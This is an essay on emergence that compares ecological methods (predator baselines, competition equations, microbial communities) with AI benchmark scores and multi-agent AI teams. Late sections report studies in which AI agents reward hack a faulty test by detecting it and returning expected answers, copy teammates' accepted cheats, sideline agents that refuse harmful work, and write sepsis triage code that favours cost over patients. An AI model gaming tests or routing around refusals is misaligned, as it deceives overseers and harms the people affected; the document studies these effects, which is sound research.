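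Reuter, Hölker and colleagues (2005), in *The concepts of emergent and collective properties in individual-based models*, tried to classify the results of such models without relying on surprise. They call a property collective if it applies equally at different levels. Biomass would be an example, since both a single perch and the whole population have it. A property is emergent if it arises from the activities of individuals but exists only at the higher level. They divide emergent properties into aggregational properties, which an observer obtains through a calculation that would make no sense for an individual, and connective properties, which depend on a network of interactions among the individuals.

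A deer population's sex ratio is aggregational, because no single deer has a sex ratio but anyone can work it out by counting. The shape of a fish school is connective, because it would disappear if the fish stopped responding to their neighbours. Salt would presumably have classed the sex ratio as collective, so the same word can mean opposite things in the two papers. Reuter and colleagues' distinction is still useful, because it separates properties that an observer creates by counting from properties that the organisms create by interacting. An AI model's accuracy on a benchmark is aggregational in this sense, because each answer is either right or wrong and the percentage comes from counting the right ones.

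Grimm and Railsback use three criteria for an emergent property: it is not simply the sum of the individuals' properties, it is of a different type from them, and it is not easy to predict from them. "Not easy" is much weaker than Salt's "wholly unpredictable", and people will disagree about what counts as easy. The criteria work best together, because the sex ratio is of a different type from anything a single deer has but fails the other two.

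They contrast emergent results with imposed ones, which the programmer has in effect written into the rules. A University of Twente course page describes imposed results as relatively predictable and independent of how the simulated agents behave. For example, if most young salmon migrate from a river to the sea in spring, a modeller could reproduce this by assigning each simulated fish a departure date from field records. The model would show a spring peak only because the modeller put it there. Alternatively, the modeller could let each fish compare its chances of growing and surviving in the river with its chances at sea, and leave when the sea is better. Any spring peak would then come from the fishes' decisions and the conditions they face.

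A modeller can tell which of these has happened by giving the fish an absurd rule. Let each one toss a weighted coin every day from 1 January and leave with probability $p$. If there are $N$ fish and none die, the expected number leaving on day $t$ is

$$D_t = N p\,(1-p)^{t-1}$$

With 1,000 fish and $p = 0.02$, about 20 leave on the first day and fewer than three on day 101, in the middle of April. There is no spring peak, so the sensible rule helped produce the peak in the earlier version. If the peak had still appeared when coin tosses replaced the rule, the modeller would have had to look for another cause. For example, ice might block the simulated river until April, so that no fish could leave earlier under either rule.

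Ecologists have made a very similar comparison with the green woodhoopoe, an African bird that lives in groups in which only the top pair breeds. The other birds can wait for years to move up, or they can scout for a vacant territory and risk being eaten by a hawk. To study how the birds decide, a team of modellers tried different decision rules and compared the resulting group sizes with those a field study had recorded over more than ten years. The model reproduced the distribution of group sizes quite well when the birds' decisions depended on their age and rank, but not when they decided at random.

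A model's failure with an absurd rule does not prove that the sensible rule is right, since several sensible rules might fit equally well. Correctly predicting patterns that the modellers did not use is more convincing evidence. Grimm and Railsback describe a model of European beech forest whose designers chose its resolution to let a known mosaic of young and old stands appear, so reproducing the mosaic was only a modest success. The model's predictions of the canopy's age structure and the locations of very old, large trees also agreed well with real forests, and nobody had considered these patterns while building or testing it.

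Most models contain both emergent and imposed results. In the Madingley Model, the food web emerges, but the growth of ocean plankton is imposed from satellite estimates. A modeller who starts from individuals also doesn't have to believe that a community is nothing more than its members, as Justus (2014) points out in *Methodological Individualism in Ecology*. Whether a result is emergent or imposed must be judged separately for each result in each model, and a modeller can do this by changing a rule and running the model again.

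### Smaller models are not components

The definition that AI researchers adopted in 2022 resembles Salt's. Under both, a property of a complex system is emergent if studying simpler things does not let us predict it. For Salt, the simpler things are the system's components, whereas in the 2022 definition they are smaller models, which are not components of the larger one.

An ecologist might study ten ponds of increasing size and use them to predict how a lake will behave. If the prediction fails, size evidently matters in a way that was not visible in the ponds, but the ecologist still has not learned whether the lake's behaviour follows from its algae, perch and pike. Similarly, a jump on a scaling curve shows that extrapolating from small models to a large one failed, but not that the large model's parts cannot fully explain the ability.

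An ability may be predictable from a model's components but not from the scores of smaller models, or the other way round. Three-digit addition was the standard example of an ability that nobody could have extrapolated. Baeumel and colleagues later found that language models use separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds when they add, so at least some of the ability follows from parts that researchers can identify. Scores on GPT-3's word-scrambling puzzles, by contrast, mostly grew smoothly with model size, so a forecaster could have extended the curve without knowing which parts of the network unscrambled the words.

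AI researchers had a practical reason for the substitution. An ecologist can examine the algae, the perch and the pike before putting them together in a tank. The developers of a language model can't examine its component skills first, because training creates them and the whole model at the same time. A test like Salt's can therefore only be useful after training, for example when a company wants to know before releasing a model whether skills it has measured separately could combine into a dangerous one. For decisions about whether to train a model at all, forecasters have to rely on extrapolation.

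### In-context learning as an imposed ability

The question of what is emergent and what is imposed also arises in AI. A language model can often pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. Developers can also use instruction tuning, in which they train a finished model further on many tasks written as instructions with good answers. Either method might produce a high score on a task that the original model could not do unaided.

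Sheng Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?*, tried to separate these effects. They ran more than 1,000 experiments, testing 18 models with between 60 million and 175 billion parameters on 22 tasks. They compared instruction-tuned models with untuned ones, and prompts that contained examples with prompts that did not. Without examples or tuning, most of the supposedly emergent abilities disappeared. Knowledge of language and memory for facts could largely explain those that remained. A small tuned model given no examples succeeded at many of the same tasks as a larger untuned model given examples. They took this as a sign that tuning mainly makes in-context learning easier to use.

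Their results are good evidence that benchmark scores from that period combined what a model could do unaided with what the prompt or tuning contributed. Lu and colleagues also suggested that the findings should ease worries about safety, because the models had not developed hidden reasoning abilities. That does not follow, because in-context learning is itself an ability of the model, and GPT-3's developers had found that larger models gained more from examples than smaller ones did. If a growing ability to learn from examples explains a jump in arithmetic, the growth of that ability still needs explaining. Anyone can also put examples in a prompt, so if a model can help plan an attack only after seeing three examples, a safety test without examples will miss a real danger.

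Earlier the same year, a Google team led by Jerry Wei tested something close to the modeller's absurd rule. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), they gave models examples with the labels reversed, so that favourable reviews were marked negative and hostile ones positive. Small models largely ignored the reversal and kept judging reviews by their ordinary meaning, while large models tended to follow it. The small models can't have been getting the rule from the examples, which at most showed them what kind of task it was. The large models were taking the rule from the prompt, an ability that had grown with scale.

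Since then, reinforcement learning on coding and science problems has made it harder to tell emergent abilities from those imposed by design. Training now partly imposes high scores in these subjects, as the assigned dates imposed the spring peak in the model that used them. Unlike the salmon modeller, an outside tester usually can't remove one part of the training and run it again. Only the developer can, and each run is very expensive for the largest models.

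## Measuring emergence against an independence baseline: predators and teams of AI agents

Ecologists who study predators have made Salt's idea measurable. They measure each predator's effect on prey when it hunts alone, calculate the effect two predators should have together if neither affects the other, and compare this independence baseline with the result in a tank that holds both. If the number of surviving prey differs from the baseline, they call the difference an emergent multiple predator effect. Soluk and Collins used such a baseline in a 1988 study of fish and stoneflies that hunt in streams, and Sih, Englund and Wooster formalised it in a 1998 review.

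### The multiplicative risk model

Suppose that 90% of the tadpoles in a tank survive with no predators, 72% survive with a newt, and 45% survive with a dragonfly larva, which lives in water and eats tadpoles. The newt spares 80% of the tadpoles that would otherwise have lived (0.72 ÷ 0.9), and the dragonfly spares half. If they hunt independently, 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36% should survive with both. The general formula, called the multiplicative risk model, is

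$$\hat S_{1,2} = \frac{S_1 \times S_2}{S_{\text{control}}}$$

where $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the proportions that survive with each predator alone and $S_{\text{control}}$ is the proportion that survives with neither. Dividing by the control stops deaths from other causes from counting twice. Multiplying the survival rates, instead of adding up the proportions eaten, means that no tadpole can die twice.

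Ecologists call it risk enhancement when fewer prey survive than the formula predicts, perhaps because one predator chases them towards the other. They call it risk reduction when more survive, perhaps because the predators get in each other's way.

The formula assumes more than independence. It also requires each predator to kill at a constant rate per surviving prey animal. If the two predators kill at rates $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and other causes of death act at rate $\mu_0$, then after time $T$

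$$S_{1,2} = e^{-(\mu_0+\mu_1+\mu_2)T} = \frac{e^{-(\mu_0+\mu_1)T} \times e^{-(\mu_0+\mu_2)T}}{e^{-\mu_0 T}}$$

which is $S_1 \times S_2 / S_{\text{control}}$ again. Under this assumption, a predator that eats four prey out of ten would eat only 2.4 out of six in the same time.

### Independent predators that fail the test

Real predators often break that assumption. Suppose a predator eats four of ten prey and is then full. Six survive, so $S_1$ is 0.6, and a second predator of the same kind, tested alone, gives the same result. If nothing else kills the prey, the model predicts that 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of them will survive both predators, or between three and four prey. But two predators that ignore each other will eat four each and leave two, so the actual survival is 0.2. An observer who trusted the model would report that the predators had helped each other, although each ate as many as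 it had alone.

Most predators fill up more gradually. When prey are scarce, a predator eats roughly in proportion to how many there are. When prey are plentiful, the time it needs to catch and digest each one limits it. Ecologists call this a type II functional response. If a predator has attack rate $a$ and handling time $h$, and there are $N$ prey, then the risk to each prey animal per unit of time is

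$$\text{risk} = \frac{a}{1 + ahN}$$

Each prey's risk rises as the number of prey falls. With $a$ = 0.5 per day and $h$ = 1 day, the risk is 0.08 per day for each of ten prey and 0.33 per day for the last one left.

McCoy, Stier and Osenberg (2012), in *Emergent effects of multiple predators on prey survival*, tested the multiplicative model on simulated predators of this kind. The predators did not affect each other, so the researchers knew the right answer. When the mixed tank contained the full number of both predators, the model always predicted too many survivors, which made independent predators appear to enhance each other's effect. For ten prey and the values of $a$ and $h$ above, their equation gives 60% survival after five days with one predator and 27% with two, whereas the multiplicative model predicts 36% with two.

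The relative error grows as the predators eat more of the prey, and it reached about 400-fold in simulations with two identical predators. The equations show that the prediction was too high, although one sentence in the article describes it as 400 times too low. The error is less serious than that ratio suggests, because both numbers being compared are tiny. After 20 days with the same values of $a$ and $h$, the model predicts that 0.004% of the prey survive when the true figure is 0.00003%, an error of about 140-fold that nobody could detect in a tank of ten prey. The nine-point error after five days is more likely to mislead an ecologist.

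Errors of that size may be common. McCoy and colleagues examined 100 earlier studies, in which prey numbers fell by 70% on average, about as much as in the five-day example with two predators. They concluded that experiments of this design had been biased towards finding risk enhancement. Reviews had nevertheless found risk reduction more often. Since the bias makes risk reduction harder to detect, the real reductions were probably larger than ecologists had reported.

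Some ecologists keep the total number of predators constant instead, replacing half of one species with the other. This removes the error if the two species hunt identically. If one has a higher attack rate, the formula usually errs the other way and suggests risk reduction. McCoy and colleagues recommend running very short experiments or replacing each prey animal as soon as a predator eats it. If neither is practical, an ecologist can estimate $a$ and $h$ for each predator and calculate the baseline from those.

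Differences among the prey can also distort the baseline. *Incorporating nonlinearity with generalized functional responses to simulate multiple predator effects* (McCoy, 2022) simulated prey of different sizes. If predators catch small tadpoles much more easily than large ones, the small ones soon disappear and the survivors are hard to catch. The multiplicative model then predicts too few survivors, by as much as 40% in some simulations, and independent predators appear to hinder each other. The effects of saturation and prey size can also cancel out, so that the model predicts the right number of survivors even though its assumptions are wrong. A search found 119 experimental studies published between 1998 and 2018. Only 15% gave any information about prey size and only 3% gave a numerical size range, so it is hard to say how many of the reported effects came from differences in size.

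McCoy describes the influence of prey size and density as nonlinear but "fundamentally predictable (and therefore not emergent)". This tightens Salt's definition so that a failed prediction counts as evidence of emergence only if it was the best prediction that observations of the components allowed. The ecologist who multiplied 0.6 by 0.6 could have predicted two survivors if someone had noticed that the predators were full.

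### The newt and the caged dragonfly

Some departures from the baseline do come from interactions. In *Nonconsumptive effects in a multiple predator system reduce the foraging efficiency*, Davenport and Chalcraft (2013) put 30 newly hatched toad tadpoles into tubs of water and leaf litter for 24 hours with a newt, a dragonfly larva, both or neither. They expressed the results as death rates, which add together under the multiplicative model. The rate was 0.83 from the newt, 0.20 from the dragonfly larva and 0.01 from other causes, for a total of 1.04, which would leave about 35% of the tadpoles alive. The observed rate with both predators present was 0.62, which leaves about 54% alive.

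To find out why, Davenport and Chalcraft put one of the predators in an opaque cup with pinholes, so that it could not hunt but the tadpoles could still detect its chemicals. A caged dragonfly cut the newt's killing rate by about half. By the fourth hour of a second experiment, more tadpoles were hiding under the leaves near a caged dragonfly than near a caged newt. Newts usually hunt in open water, so the hiding left them fewer tadpoles to catch. When Davenport and Chalcraft recalculated the baseline using the newt's killing rate beside a caged dragonfly, they got 0.63, almost exactly the observed rate.

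Whether this effect is emergent depends on which observations we may use to predict it. Nobody could have predicted it from tubs with one predator each, but we can predict it from tubs in which one predator hunts and the tadpoles can smell the other. Ecologists call it a higher-order interaction when one species changes how two others affect each other.

Davenport and Chalcraft argued convincingly that the bias McCoy and colleagues had described did not explain their result, because that bias creates false risk enhancement and they had found risk reduction. They also argued that a model that ignored saturation would not have predicted the result so well if saturation had mattered. This argument is weaker, because errors can cancel, as McCoy later showed.

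A mixed tank also holds more predators than the single-predator tanks it is compared with. *The Effects of Multiple Predator Species on the Prey's Risk of Predation* (Vance-Chalcraft, 2003) tested six pairs of stream predators on mayfly larvae. In the laboratory, the risk to the prey was often up to 15% lower than the model predicted. But at the same predator density, the shortfall was similar whether the predators belonged to one species or several. An ecologist who had tested only mixed pairs might have attributed the shortfall to the combination of species, when crowding would have been enough to explain it.

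### Whether a mixture beats its best member

Ecologists who grow plants in mixtures often apply a stricter test by asking whether a mixture yields more than its best species would alone on the same land. Beating the average yield of the species grown alone is not enough for a farmer who wants the largest harvest, because the farmer could sow only the best species.

Suppose that species A yields 800 grams per square metre alone and species B yields 400. If someone sows half the ground with each and neither affects the other, the mixture should yield 400 + 200 = 600 grams. A mixture can exceed this baseline in two ways. The better species may take over some of the other's space, or both may do better than their share of the ground would suggest, for instance because their roots draw water from different depths. Loreau and Hector published a formula in 2001 that separates the two:

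$$\Delta Y = N\,\overline{\Delta RY}\;\overline{M} + N\,\operatorname{cov}(\Delta RY, M)$$

Here $\Delta Y$ is the extra yield of the mixture, $N$ is the number of species and $M$ is a species' yield when grown alone. A species' $\Delta RY$ is its yield in the mixture divided by $M$, minus the share of the ground sown with it. The bars are averages over the species. The first term is the complementarity effect, which is positive when the species do better than expected on average. The second is the selection effect, which is positive when the species that gain are those with high yields.

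| Outcome (grams per square metre) | A | B | Total | Complementarity | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 400 | 200 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| A takes over | 600 | 100 | 700 | 0 | 100 |
| Both do better | 560 | 280 | 840 | 240 | 0 |

The mixture in the second row beats the baseline but yields less than the 800 grams that A would produce alone. Only the last mixture passes the best-member test. A mixture can fail this test even when its species help each other. If each species yielded 15% more than its share of the baseline, the total would be 690 grams and the extra 90 would all be complementarity, but the farmer would still get more by sowing only A. The best-member test therefore helps the farmer decide what to plant, but it is a poor way to find out whether the plants interact.

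### AI teams that answer questions

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, often using tools such as web search or a code editor. Developers combine agents into teams, and both of the ecologists' tests apply to these teams. The independence baseline is the number of problems that at least one member should solve if they all work separately. The best-member test compares the team's performance with that of its best agent working alone.

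Calculating the independence baseline from average scores can go badly wrong. Take a benchmark with equal numbers of easy and hard items, and two agents that each solve 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each has an average of 50%. If their successes were independent across the whole benchmark, at least one of them would solve 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% of the items. Item by item the answer is different. At least one agent solves 99% of the easy items and 19% of the hard ones, which averages 59%. In general, if $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two agents' chances of solving an item,

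$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2) - \operatorname{cov}(p_1, p_2)$$

where the bars are averages over items and the covariance measures how far the agents find the same items easy. Here it is 0.16, the whole gap between 75% and 59%. A researcher who used the averages might conclude that the agents had hindered each other when they had never exchanged a word. Prey of different sizes cause the same kind of error. The remedy is to run each agent several times on every item and calculate the baseline one item at a time.

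Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, gave teams of four models 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. The models discussed each question for four rounds and then voted. The researchers say that the teams fell short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%, but these percentages come from a different comparison. They measure the gap to a perfect selector, which scores a point whenever at least one member is right. The scores show how much the choice of baseline matters:

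| Benchmark | Team | Best single model | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.0% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.0% | 78.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 51.0% | 52.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (text only) | 28.0% | 29.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 63.0% | 73.5% | 79.0% |

On four of the benchmarks, the team came within two points of the best single model, a difference too small to mean much with 100 questions. It was clearly worse only on MATH-500. The perfect selector is also an unfair standard on multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses raise its score. Four agents guessing at random among four options would include the right answer 68% of the time, and discussion could not reveal which guess was right.

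Their experiments with ranking tasks are better evidence that teams waste expertise. In one, the agents ranked 15 items by usefulness after a crash on the Moon, and one agent had NASA's expert reasoning. Even when the others knew which agent was the expert, the team's error was 82% larger than the expert's own. The others tended to propose compromises between the expert's ranking and their own, and teams that did this more often performed worse. In Loreau and Hector's terms, these teams lacked a selection effect, because the best member did not dominate. The agents were small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, so stronger ones may behave differently.

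Later the same year, some of the same researchers reported a team that beat both baselines, in *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026). Three models practised on 15 competition problems while one of them revised the rules for their discussions, such as who speaks when and who checks the result. The researchers then fixed the best rules and tested the team on five mathematics and physics benchmarks. The team averaged 66.7%. Its best member averaged 48.8% alone, and 58.7% with about the same total computation as the team. Picking a correct answer whenever at least one member had found one separately would have given 59.0%.

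Pappu and colleagues take the last comparison as evidence that discussion produced solutions that no member had found alone. That is plausible, but the team also had more chances, because it ran a separate discussion under each of up to ten sets of rules before one member chose the final answer. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts, so a fair comparison would give a selector as many attempts to choose from as the team had. The comparison with equal computation partly addresses this objection. One transcript is also persuasive evidence for their interpretation. All three models got a problem wrong at first, then o3-mini supplied the key idea but miscounted, DeepSeek-V3 corrected the count, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked the reasoning.

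A second team, trained on science questions, scored 72.8%, below the 79.6% of its perfect selector. Its discussions produced at least one correct answer for 87.9% of the questions, but the team did not always select a correct answer as its final one.

### AI teams that divide the work

Many teams split a job into parts instead of answering the same question several times, and researchers usually compare these teams with one agent that does the whole job. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, giving teams and single agents the same total computation budget. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the average score from 0.35 to 0.63, a gain of 81%. On a crafting task in the game Minecraft, agents working separately lowered the average score from 0.57 to 0.17,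 a loss of 70%. The average effect of using a team was close to zero.

The tasks explain much of the difference. One agent can read a company's regulatory filings while another searches the news, but crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. In one example, the team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although a single agent could do the whole job in three turns.

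In one of the team structures that Kim and colleagues tested, called "independent", the agents work without communicating and the system joins their outputs without comparing them. Despite its name, this structure is not an independence baseline, because each agent has only part of the computation budget and a low score may simply mean that each had too little. The comparison is enough for a developer to decide whether to use a team, but it does not isolate the effect of interaction.

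Kim and colleagues also report that this structure amplified errors 17-fold. That figure is an estimate of extra work, based on records of the agents' actions. The proportion of failed tasks rose much less, from 53% for single agents to 63%.

Some effects of teamwork were predictable. A statistical model based on properties such as the number of tools and a single agent's score picked the best structure for 87% of the combinations not used to fit it. Teams tended not to help when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. Scores on an unfamiliar kind of task were much harder to predict.

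Teams can also differ from single agents in how safely they behave. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared the two on 12 tasks that set business goals against ethical ones. Teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. In the consulting tasks, some agents refused to help with a harmful proposal, and the rest stopped emailing them and carried on. A team may therefore need only one willing member to continue work that a single agent would have stopped by refusing. Refusals explained only part of the ethics gap. For Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.9 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale, and 2.3 points higher after the researchers removed every refusal.

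Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. One task they gave the agents was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money. Catching 95% of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients means treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, and discharging the others costs $500 each, so the average is at least $1,445.

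The researchers gave the job to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. A second task was to recommend news articles from a collection in which the most popular ones were mostly false. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models. A company that had tested only a single Mythos Preview agent could not have forecast how a team of copies would behave, and testing a team on the news task would have given false reassurance about sepsis.

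Srinivasan and colleagues used two baselines: a single agent with the ordinary instructions, and a single agent whose instructions had two extra sentences making it responsible for safety. They needed the second because some of their remedies also added safety instructions. Without it, a remedy might have seemed to fix the teamwork when it had only reminded the agents to be careful.

Neither is an independence baseline, and it is hard to see how anyone could build one for this task. A programmer agent that writes only the code for loading patient records has no sepsis detection rate of its own, so there are no individual rates to multiply. The experiment does show that organising the same model differently can change the result, which is useful to a developer choosing between a team and a single agent.

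To explain the gap, the researchers had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Adjusting statistically for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. This suggests that the programmers each looked after their own part of the program and not the whole, but the evidence is a correlation, and on the news task the correlation held consistently for only one model.

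The remedies are stronger evidence because the researchers chose which teams received them. Making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, and having the manager write a safety specification, brought most teams close to the level of a single agent. Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents may behave differently in teams than alone for reasons unrelated to teamwork. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass, and told them not to cheat and to report any task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, for example by writing code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer. In teams that shared a record of everyone's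 submissions, 33% cheated in the first round.

The record was still empty in that round, so no agent could have copied another. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given this sentence, 30 cheated, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams did so after Vaid removed it from their instructions. Without these two experiments, the difference between 7% and 33% would have made cheating look like an emergent property of teams.

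In later rounds, other agents did have an effect. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also planted cheats so that the records agents saw differed in only one respect. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for another OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

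Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, and Vaid assigned one agent in each network to cheat in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. This comparison is weaker evidence than the planted records, because Vaid assigned only one cheater per network and the others appeared as the experiment ran.

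Some agents in the networks had cheated before any neighbour did, and Vaid ran a separate experiment to find out why. Only 2 of 314 agents cheated in teams with an empty record, whether large or small. But when agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated. The baseline for an agent in a network should therefore be an agent whose neighbours are honest and failing. Comparing it with a lone agent would overstate the importance of copying.

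Like Davenport and Chalcraft's caged dragonfly, the planted records are used to measure how one agent responds to another before a whole group interacts. A forecaster who knew only how often agents cheat alone would not have predicted that cheating would spread through the networks. Also measuring the agents' response to a planted cheat could have allowed the forecaster to predict the spread on the first problem, but might have led to the same prediction on the second, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

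## Predicting a community from its pairs and a capability from its skills

An ecologist who wants to predict a community of four species can study each species alone, then every pair, then every trio. Each step adds information about how the species affect one another. Under this approach, a property of the community is emergent if the best prediction from smaller combinations is wrong, and the size of the error shows how much those combinations left out. Davenport and Chalcraft did something similar when they measured how a newt hunts beside a caged dragonfly and then recalculated their baseline.

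### The competition equations

A population living alone on a steady supply of food usually grows quickly at first and then levels off at some maximum, $K$. The Lotka–Volterra competition equations describe this growth and let other species take up some of the room:

$$\frac{dN_i}{dt} = r_i N_i\,\frac{K_i - N_i - \sum_{j \neq i}\alpha_{ij}N_j}{K_i}$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of individuals of species $i$, and $r_i$ is its growth rate when there is plenty of room. The fraction is the share of room still free. The coefficient $\alpha_{ij}$ is how much room one individual of species $j$ takes from species $i$, relative to one individual of species $i$. If it is 0.5, two individuals of $j$ take as much room as one of $i$. A negative coefficient means species $j$ helps species $i$.

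An ecologist can get every $r$ and $K$ by growing species alone, and every $\alpha$ by growing them in pairs. The equations then predict any larger community without further measurements.

### Four protozoa in a test tube

Vandermeer (1969), in *The Competitive Structure of Communities*, tested whether a community can be predicted from its pairs, using four single-celled animals: *Paramecium aurelia*, *P. caudatum*, *P. bursaria* and a species of *Blepharisma*. He kept them in test tubes, and each day he removed a tenth of the liquid to count them and replaced it with fresh medium containing the bacteria they ate. He grew each species alone, then grew all six pairs and adjusted the competition coefficients by trial and error until the model's curves fitted the counts.

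It is possible to work out roughly what these measurements imply. Alone, *P. aurelia* levelled off at 671 and *P. caudatum* at 366. The coefficient for the effect of *P. caudatum* on *P. aurelia* was 1.75, and the reverse effect was 0.30. When both populations stop growing,

$$N_a + 1.75\,N_c = 671, \qquad 0.30\,N_a + N_c = 366$$

which gives about 64 *P. aurelia* and 347 *P. caudatum*. For *Blepharisma*, that much competition is equivalent to 0.25 × 64 + 0.60 × 347 ≈ 224 of its own kind, more than its maximum of 194, so it should decline. The same sum for *P. bursaria* gives 327, against a maximum of 230.

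Vandermeer's full simulation also predicted that *P. bursaria* would die out, *Blepharisma* would fall to very low numbers and the other two species would persist. The same happened in the real tubes with all four species, and the simulation ranked the species correctly at nearly every point in time.

To judge how well the equations predicted exact numbers, Vandermeer compared their errors for four species with their errors for pairs, since they could hardly be expected to do better with four species than with two. The table gives the mean squared difference between the logarithms of the observed and predicted numbers.

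| Species | Error in pairs | Error with all four |
|---|---|---|
| *P. aurelia* | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| *P. caudatum* | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| *P. bursaria* | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| *Blepharisma* | 0.26 | 1.28 |

*Blepharisma* was the only species whose numbers the pairs predicted badly. Its error of 1.28 means the prediction was typically wrong by a factor of about three. *Blepharisma* was always more numerous than predicted, so something about the mixture must have weakened the competition it faced. The pairs were still enough to predict which species would survive.

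Vandermeer had expected predictions from the pairs to fail. He chose simple organisms from different places because they seemed least likely to have complicated relationships. He hoped the equations would fail even for these organisms, which would have been strong evidence that the equations fail almost everywhere. Their success is much weaker evidence about other communities, and he presented it as a single example.

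The success also doesn't show that the coefficients describe real relationships. Taylor, in *The hidden complexity of simple models*, points out that in three of the six pairs one species appeared to benefit and the other to suffer, as if one were eating the other. For instance, each *P. bursaria* seemed to make room for two more *P. aurelia*. The equations left out the bacteria, which were also growing, and the protozoa may have affected each other only through this shared food. Taylor simulated a food web of eight species, hid the three plants and fitted equations to the five animals. The fitted curves closely resembled the true ones, but according to the coefficients a top consumer was the prey of animals below it. Coefficients like these may change if the hidden species change, so a prediction from pairs is only reliable under conditions close to those of the pair experiments.

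### Higher-order interactions and their imitations

In the competition equations, a higher-order interaction is a joint effect of two species on a third that their separate effects don't explain. Vandermeer wrote it as an extra term in the numerator:

$$K_i - N_i - \sum_j \alpha_{ij}N_j + \sum_{j,k}\beta_{ijk}N_jN_k$$

A positive $\beta$ means that two competitors do less harm together than the sum of their separate effects. Vandermeer gave the example of a species that lives all along a stream. Either of two competitors alone drives it out of the upstream section. Together they drive it out of only that same section, so their joint effect is half what the sum predicts. Such overlap could explain the surplus of *Blepharisma*.

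Billick and Case (1994), in *Higher Order Interactions in Ecological Communities*, warn that an ecologist may detect a higher-order interaction for three reasons. A third species may really change how two others affect each other, as the dragonfly did when it made tadpoles hide. The ecologist may have failed to measure something that matters, or may have made wrong assumptions about how the separate effects combine.

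A wrong assumption about how effects combine can easily produce a false result. Imagine a pond that holds 100 snails when they have no competitors, 50 with competitor B, 50 with competitor C and 25 with both. An ecologist who adds the two losses of 50 expects no snails to be left when both competitors are present, and concludes from the remaining 25 that B and C interfere with each other. If the ecologist instead assumes that each competitor halves the population, the expected number is 25 and there is no sign of interference. Billick and Case point out that taking logarithms of the data, or measuring growth rates instead of population sizes, changes the assumption under test in this way, often without the researchers saying so.

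For bacteria, adding up the effects of individual species seems to be a poor baseline for predicting their joint effect. Baichman-Kass, Song and Friedman tested thousands of small communities to see how several species jointly affect another (*Competitive interactions between culturable bacteria are highly non-additive*).

Billick and Case also distinguish higher-order interactions from indirect effects, which are chains of ordinary pair effects. If pike eat perch and perch eat water fleas, adding pike helps the fleas because there are fewer perch, and experiments on pairs can predict this indirect effect. If the perch also hide from the pike and each eats fewer fleas, the pike have changed how each perch affects the fleas. This is a higher-order interaction, and no experiment on pairs would reveal it.

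### Bacteria that fail in pairs but survive together

Friedman, Higgins and Gore (2017), in *Community structure follows simple assembly rules in microbial microcosms*, grew mixtures of up to eight species of soil bacteria. They put each mixture through five cycles, each with 48 hours of growth followed by a 1,500-fold dilution into fresh food. At the end they counted each species' colonies, which they could tell apart by appearance.

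Their rule used only the outcomes of the pair contests, with no growth equations. A species should survive if it can coexist in pairs with all the other survivors, and die out if any survivor excludes it. For mixtures of three species, the rule predicted survival with about 90% accuracy. For mixtures of seven or eight, Friedman and colleagues also needed the results for trios to reach a similar level. Eight species form 28 pairs and 56 trios, so testing them all takes 84 experiments, about a third of the 247 possible mixtures.

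Chang, Bajić and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent coexistence in multispecies microbial communities*, worked in the opposite direction, starting with 12 stable communities and running hundreds of contests between pairs of their members under the same conditions. Each community had between three and ten species, according to *microbial communities are more than the sum of their parts*, a summary from CNB-CSIC, the Spanish institute where one of the researchers works. Most often, one species drove out the other. The bacteria formed a clear hierarchy, which ruled out a popular explanation that species coexist because each beats one rival and loses to another, as in rock-paper-scissors. Chang and colleagues concluded that coexistence is emergent.

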